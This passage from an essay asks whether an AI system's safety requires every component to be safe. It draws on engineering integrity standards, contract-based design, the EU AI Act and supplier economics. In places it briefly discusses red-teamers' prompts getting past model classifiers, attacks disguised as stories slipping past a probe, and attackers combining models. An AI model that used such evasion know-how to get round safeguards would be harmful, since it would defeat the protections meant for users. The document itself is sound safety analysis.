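Zhou and colleagues also prove a result in the opposite direction. They represent what a skill can do as the set of all sequences of its abilities, *G*(*s*). Two skills together can perform every sequence that either could perform alone, plus new sequences that mix their abilities. If *Q* is the set of safe sequences, then

*G*(*s*₁ ⊕ *s*₂) ⊆ *Q* implies *G*(*s*₁) ⊆ *Q* and *G*(*s*₂) ⊆ *Q*

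where ⊕ means using the skills together. In words, if the combination is safe, each skill is safe. Spera proves the same for abilities: every subset of a safe set is safe.

If this held for all components, it would prove the necessity claim, because a system with an unsafe component could never be safe. But both proofs assume that adding a component never removes an ability. That assumption is reasonable for skills that only let an agent do more, but false for safeguards, which are meant to remove abilities.

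Suppose the laboratory supply company adds a block that stops any outgoing message containing customers' records:

| Components | Can the records leak? |
|---|---|
| Record reader | No |
| Message sender | No |
| Record reader and message sender | Yes |
| Record reader, message sender and a working block | No |

The reader and the sender are unsafe together, but adding the block makes the system safe. If a single tool both read records and sent messages, the company would have a safe system with an unsafe component. Spera's rules cannot describe this case. They can state that reading and sending together allow a leak, but not that a block prevents it.

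Anthropic measured a less perfect version of the same effect. The model's training alone stopped few of the red-teamers' prompts, but the model and two classifiers together stopped nearly all of them. The company's block has to work, so using an unsafe tool makes the system more dependent on it.

A narrower version of the one-way result still holds. If the safeguards stay the same and the user only adds skills that do not interfere with them, a skill that can do harm despite those safeguards can still do it after the user installs others. The necessity claim is therefore true of such skills, provided that we judge each one together with the safeguards around it.

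Even this version is about what an agent can do, not what it will do. Wang and colleagues gave six models the same harmful request with different skills installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, but in only 11 or 12 of 18 with one or two skills. The test was small and recorded only what the models wrote, but it gives no sign that more skills made the models more likely to comply. Zhou and colleagues likewise report that a model's own safety behaviour sometimes interrupted a run.

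Safeguards can also add dangers. The reactor's rule for freezing the controls was a precaution against faults, but it caused the overheating. In an example from Kroll and colleagues, a faulty update to a security scanner crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

### Certifying components by contract

Contract-based design, a method for engineering systems that combine software and machinery, offers a way to certify components separately even if they can be harmless alone and harmful together. Each component has a contract that lists what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

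For two components with assumptions *A*₁ and *A*₂ and guarantees *G*₁ and *G*₂, a designer has to show that:

- each component delivers its guarantee whenever its assumption holds;
- *G*₁ makes *A*₂ true, and *G*₂ makes *A*₁ true;
- *G*₁ and *G*₂ together rule out the harm.

Different teams can test the first condition separately for each component. The other two concern how the components fit together. If each component's guarantee depends on the other's, the designer must also show that the reasoning is not circular, for instance by proving that both assumptions hold at the start and that neither component can be the first to break its contract.

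The reactor's rule for freezing the controls assumed that the cooling was already sufficient, but nothing guaranteed this just after catalyst was added. A designer who had written this assumption down and compared it with the procedure for adding catalyst could have found the problem, and might have required the computer to increase the cooling first.

Writing down an assumption is not enough if nobody checks it. *Engineering a Safer World* describes the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose software engineers had been explicitly told that certain signals from the landing legs meant that the spacecraft had landed. But the legs normally also produced such signals when they unfolded during the descent, so the software shut down the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed.

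Spera offers two reasons why contracts do not solve the problem. One is that in the smallest example, neither component breaks a guarantee. This is not a strong objection, because the message sender's contract could include the assumption that no other component gives the sender customers' records. A check would then show that adding the record reader violates that assumption.

Spera's other reason is that contract methods usually verify a fixed system, whereas an AI agent's abilities can grow, so someone would have to repeat the check whenever a user installed a skill. Wang and colleagues built a program that repeats the check in less than a thousandth of a second and either blocks the new skill or issues a warning. But it checks only their ten rules, and it relies on the same method of identifying abilities that produced so many false alarms.

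They also mention a way to limit permissions that would avoid much of this checking. Normally, an agent with two tools has all the permissions of both. Under this limit, when data passes from one tool to another, the agent may do with it only what both tools have permission to do. The combination never has a permission that either tool lacks, so if each tool's permissions are safe, the combination's are too. The sufficiency claim then holds by design for this kind of harm, but the company's assistant could no longer email customers their own records unless someone made an exception.

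Contracts are harder to write for AI components than for valves. Developers can rarely guarantee anything absolutely about a language model, so a filter's contract would have to be statistical, such as missing no more than 5 percent of harmful requests. That figure would be reliable only if requests resembled those in the test, and an attacker can write requests that don't. The filter would also need access to all the relevant text, which Anthropic's separate classifiers lacked when harm was spread over the prompt and the answer.

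Contracts also offer little protection when the attacker combines the components, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments. The developer of the stronger model cannot check its contract against that of another company's weaker model, and may never learn that someone is using the two together.

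## Do standards and laws require a minimum from every component?

Safety standards for cars and chemical plants have set minimums for components for decades, but each part's minimum depends on the harm its failure could cause. The minimum can be lower if an independent part guards against the same harm, and a part that cannot affect safety may need no safety rating. EU law on AI places most duties on the firm responsible for the whole system, while that firm's suppliers mainly owe it information and help.

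### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. As *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* explains, the standard defines safety through risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Designers work out how much a safety function must reduce a risk, and that amount determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4.

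Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, treat the level as a measure of performance. For a function that acts only occasionally, the measure is the probability that it fails when needed:

| Level | Probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

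Analog Devices' *When Two Isn't Better Than One* lists two requirements in addition to a good calculated failure rate: the design must be free of errors, and the hardware must tolerate a minimum number of faults. The fault-tolerance requirement keeps designers from relying too much on reliability calculations.

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. Engineers score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), for how often drivers are in a situation where the hazard matters (1 to 4), and for how hard it would be to keep control (1 to 3). The standard uses a table to turn these scores into a level, but adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 mean C, B and A. Below that, the standard requires only ordinary quality management, or QM. A steering lock that engages while the car is moving scores 3 + 4 + 3, so the requirement to prevent it gets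 level D.

### Splitting a requirement between two parts

ISO 26262 lets engineers replace one demanding requirement with two easier ones, a method called decomposition. For the steering lock, the controller's software could keep the lock from engaging unless the car is standing still, and a separate circuit could cut power to the lock's motor whenever the wheels turn. Either measure would prevent the accident by itself, so the engineers may develop both to level B instead of D.

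A set of engineering notes titled *ASIL Decomposition* lists the permitted splits:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | D + QM, C + A, or B + B |
| C | C + QM, or B + A |
| B | B + QM, or A + A |
| A | A + QM |

If we count QM as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4, the two parts always add up to the original level.

According to *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011), both parts must address the same safety goal and bring about the same safe state, which here is an open lock. They must also be sufficiently independent. Otherwise, both keep the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). If the controller and the circuit both read the same speed sensor, one fault in it could make both fail, much as the opening of the Challenger's joint made both O-rings fail. The engineers would then need a second sensor, or a shared one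 developed to level D.

Engineers write the new level as B(D) to record that it came from level D. When they put the two parts together, they still have to test the result to the standard of level D.

Developing a component to a lower level usually costs less, which gives companies a reason to claim more independence between components than there is. A 2013 conference paper, also called *ASIL Decomposition*, by people who helped develop the standard, reports that some companies apply the method in ways that don't fully match its intent. It also explains that decomposition covers systematic failures, meaning design mistakes that recur whenever the same conditions do. Decomposition does not relax the limits on random hardware failures, such as a worn-out chip.

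### The more cautious arithmetic of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 has a comparable rule for "systematic capability", a rating of how well an element's developers guarded against design mistakes. If two sufficiently independent elements are each rated *N*, the pair counts as at most *N* + 1. For example, two elements at level 1 make a level 2, and two at level 2 make a level 3 (Microchip, *Rationale*). Designers may do this only once, so they cannot reach level 4 by combining pairs. *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511* (Ricque, 2013) quotes nearly the same rule from the process industry's standard.

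Multiplying failure probabilities would give a bigger improvement. Suppose two channels each fail 1 time in 200 when needed, which is in the range for SIL 2. If they failed independently, both would fail 1 time in 40,000, which is in the range for SIL 4. But if 5 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that defeats both, the joint failure rate is

0.05 × 0.005 + (0.95 × 0.005)² ≈ 0.00027

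or about 1 in 3,700, which is only SIL 3. This is an analogy and not the rule's derivation, because the standard sets no failure rate for design mistakes. But it shows why one step up is a sensible amount of credit when independence is imperfect.

Designers also have to justify the claim of independence. Kenexis' *Systematic Safety Integrity* explains that they must analyse common causes of failure and show that interference is unlikely enough for the safety level in question. A higher level therefore needs stronger evidence.

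### Parts with no safety rating

Part 9 of ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars (ISO, 2018), sets criteria for when components with different safety ratings may share a system. The main one is freedom from interference, which means that a failure in one component cannot spread to another and break a safety requirement.

Suppose a music player with no safety rating runs on the same computer as the steering lock's software. The player could overwrite the lock's memory, use up the processor time the lock needs or corrupt the lock's messages. If the engineers can show that the computer prevents all three, they can develop the music player like any other consumer software. Otherwise, they have to develop it to level D as well. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, calls these two approaches "mixed" and "maximum" design.

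Freedom from interference is a weaker condition than the independence required for decomposition. A power cut that stops both the music player and the lock's controller doesn't count as interference, because neither caused the other to fail. But two parts that are meant to back each other up may not be independent if they share a power supply, since one power cut could stop both.

The rule also adds to the analysis of cut sets, because the laboratory supply company's currency converter may need a minimum level of safety even though it is in none of them. If the converter shares memory with the permission check, a bug in it could overwrite the list of approved customers. The company can ignore the converter's quality only after ruling this out.

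Under these standards, the necessity claim is false if it means that every component must reach the level required of the whole. A function can meet level D with two parts at level B, or with one part at D and another that has no safety rating. The limit claim is also false, because in the first case the whole has a higher rating than either part. The standards do set a minimum that depends on a part's role. Each part in a B + B split must reach B and achieve the safety goal by itself. However, these rules reflect what experienced engineers accept, not measurements showing that two parts at B are as safe as one at D.

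### Can a learned component have an integrity level?

A component's integrity level depends heavily on how people develop it. At the higher levels, for example, engineers trace each piece of software to a requirement and check that tests have exercised it. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set by training. Nobody can trace one of those numbers to a requirement, so a developer can't simply build a neural-network classifier to level B.

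Test results could replace some of this evidence. If a filter's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5 percent when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. Ruling out a miss rate above 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 harmful cases without a miss, and ruling out one above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. The result holds only while real cases resemble the tests, and an attacker can choose cases that don't.

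Many AI safeguards are far from these levels. Google's selected probe would barely fall within the SIL 1 range on short attack requests, and it would fall outside every range in the table on attacks disguised as stories.

Showing that two learned safeguards are independent also takes many test cases. Yang's test contained 560 harmful actions. Even if a pair of safeguards had never missed the same action, the test would have shown only that their joint miss rate was probably below about 0.5 percent.

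Cars with automated driving raise the same problem. *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019) covers the whole chain from cameras and radar to the algorithms that interpret the data and decide what to do. It extends the analysis of shared failures to technological shortcomings, where nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough. For example, a vision system may miss a pedestrian against a low sun, and a second system trained on similar pictures may miss the same pedestrian, even if a different company wrote it and it runs on a different chip.

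ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles. It covers faulty design, random hardware errors and "output insufficiencies", such as failing to detect a pedestrian. Developers have to derive requirements for the AI from the safety of the whole vehicle, check whether their data are suitable, argue with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the system in use. The result is more like a safety argument for one particular system than a rating that a component could keep when used in another product.

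The D + QM split avoids this problem by letting developers leave the learned component unrated and assign the whole safety requirement to a conventional program that checks its actions. The laboratory supply company could assign the requirement for hazardous sales to the permission check, provided every order must pass through the check and the model cannot alter the check's data. The company then wouldn't need to prove anything about the model's judgement. This works only if a conventional program can recognize the harm, as it can when it checks an order against a list of restricted solvents. It would not work for instructions on making explosives, because they can be worded in too many ways to list.

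### What the EU requires of providers and suppliers

The EU's AI Act puts its requirements for high-risk AI systems on the provider, roughly the firm that sells the system or puts it into use under its own name. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The requirements, such as those on accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight, apply to the whole system, and the Act doesn't set a maximum failure rate for each model or filter inside it.

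In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to delay its high-risk rules, including those for suppliers, which were due to start applying in August 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Article 25 of the AI Act determines who is responsible when several firms are involved. Under the amended text, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives an example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and turns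 it into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes responsible for the tool, although it didn't build the model.

The chat system's original provider has to help the new provider. Under the amendment, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

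Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies a model, tool or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models are exempt. The agreement therefore covers what the supplier must share, and the provider has to decide whether the component is good enough. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the example of an insurance-claims tool that one firm builds on another's model and a third customizes. Their contracts need to settle who can explain the model, who controls updates and who supports the official assessment.

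For AI in regulated products, the Act does single out "safety components". The amended definition covers any part meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and any part whose failure would endanger health and safety. DLA Piper's example is AI that detects overheating and shuts a machine down, as opposed to AI that saves energy in a factory. The definition is close to the engineers' question about what a part's failure could do, but it makes no allowance for a backup, so a shutdown system counts as a safety component even if a second one would take over when it failed.

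Another of the amendments applies to a provider's safeguards as a whole. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. In their explanation, the lawmakers mention refusal training, filters and usage restrictions as possible measures. Taken together, the measures must be up to date and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get around them. A provider could meet this standard with one weak filter among several good safeguards.

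### Four approved systems in one hospital

CERRE also describes an imaginary hospital with four AI systems from different companies. Each has passed its own assessment and performs acceptably alone. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and System C uses the estimate to set how readily it raises alarms on the ward. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

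A's maker then releases a routine update that makes A more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now describes a different group of patients, so B and C may receive inputs outside the range their makers tested. C's warnings could get worse even though A has improved and C has not changed.

The maker planned the update in advance, so it probably doesn't count as a substantial modification of A, and nobody has modified the other three. A new assessment might therefore not be required, even though the risk to patients has changed. Contract-based design would have recorded C's assumption about what A's scores mean, but someone would still have to check it after each update and be responsible for the result.

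### Why a supplier may do too little

A supplier pays for its own safety work, but much of the benefit goes to other firms. How much this matters depends on how the firms' efforts combine. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer contrasted the weakest-link case with a best-shot case, in which only the largest effort counts. Varian applies both cases to system reliability.

Suppose a model supplier gains $10 million if a product is safe, and the firm that sells the product gains $90 million. Each can spend any amount on safety. The chance of failure is e⁻ˣ, where *x* is the effort that counts, in millions of dollars, so each extra million removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. A firm with *v* million dollars at stake stops spending once the chance of failure falls to 1/*v*, because beyond that point another dollar of effort brings it less than a dollar.

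| | Chance of failure when each firm decides alone | Chance of failure that is best for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 10% | 2% |
| Best shot | 1.1% | 1% |

In the weakest-link case, the supplier stops at 10 percent, and the product firm has no reason to spend more than the supplier. The result could be even worse, because either firm will do little if it expects the other to do little. In the best-shot case, the product firm does all the work, and the outcome is nearly ideal. A shortfall by the supplier therefore matters far more when its component has no backup.

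In the best-shot case, the wrong firm can still end up doing the work. A model's developer may be able to fix a weakness more cheaply than its customers, but the customers may have more to lose and so do the work themselves. Backups can also weaken incentives. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding people who could each do a task alone can make a system less reliable, because each may leave the work to the others.

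Making the supplier pay for every failure would not solve the weakest-link problem. If the supplier had to compensate the product firm for its full $90 million loss, the product firm would receive $90 million whether or not the product was safe, so it would spend nothing on safety and the product would always fail. Varian's proposed standard of care avoids this because a supplier that meets it owes nothing, so the product firm still has a reason to take care. Here the standard would be the effort that reduces the risk to 2 percent. This is an economic argument for requiring a minimum from every component, but only where safety depends on the weakest one. Counting harm to the public, which neither firm does, would justify a stricter standard.

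The firms could also solve the problem by contract. Reducing the risk from 10 to 2 percent would leave the supplier about $0.8 million worse off and the product firm about $5.6 million better off, so the product firm could pay the supplier to reduce it. Or they could share the $100 million equally. Each would then have $50 million at stake and would choose a risk of 1/50, the 2 percent that is best for both.

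### What film contracts do instead

Film-makers have long had to write contracts for projects that one poor contribution can spoil. Caves explains that these contracts rarely try to specify good work, because collaborators can often see whether someone has done a job well but could not prove it to a court. The contracts instead set out who decides what happens next and how people are paid.

A screenwriter, for instance, may write a synopsis, a full draft, a revision and a polish as separate steps. The producer pays for each step and can stop after any of them. An AI company could buy a filter the same way, first paying for a trial version and continuing only if it catches attacks that the company's other safeguards miss.

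The comparison fails after delivery. Caves notes that the supplier of a creative input can usually add nothing more once the work is in the film, unless someone pays for a rewrite. An AI supplier can keep changing its component for years. Updates can repair weaknesses, but they can also invalidate the tests on which the buyer relied, so a contract for a model, unlike one for a script, needs terms on updates.

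The last person to sign on to a film can also demand more from the producer, because everyone else has already committed time and money. Some sought-after people insist on "play-or-pay" deals, which pay them even if the producer cancels the film. An AI company that has built its product around one model may be in a similar position to the producer when it asks the supplier for test access or a safety repair. It would have more bargaining power if it settled those terms before building, or kept a second model ready.

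Major participants in a film often receive a share of its revenue or profit. Caves reports that experts disagree about how much this motivates them, and that the studio, which keeps the accounts, can inflate costs to shrink everyone else's share of the profit. A model supplier whose pay depended on the number of safety incidents would face the same problem if only the product firm kept the incident records.
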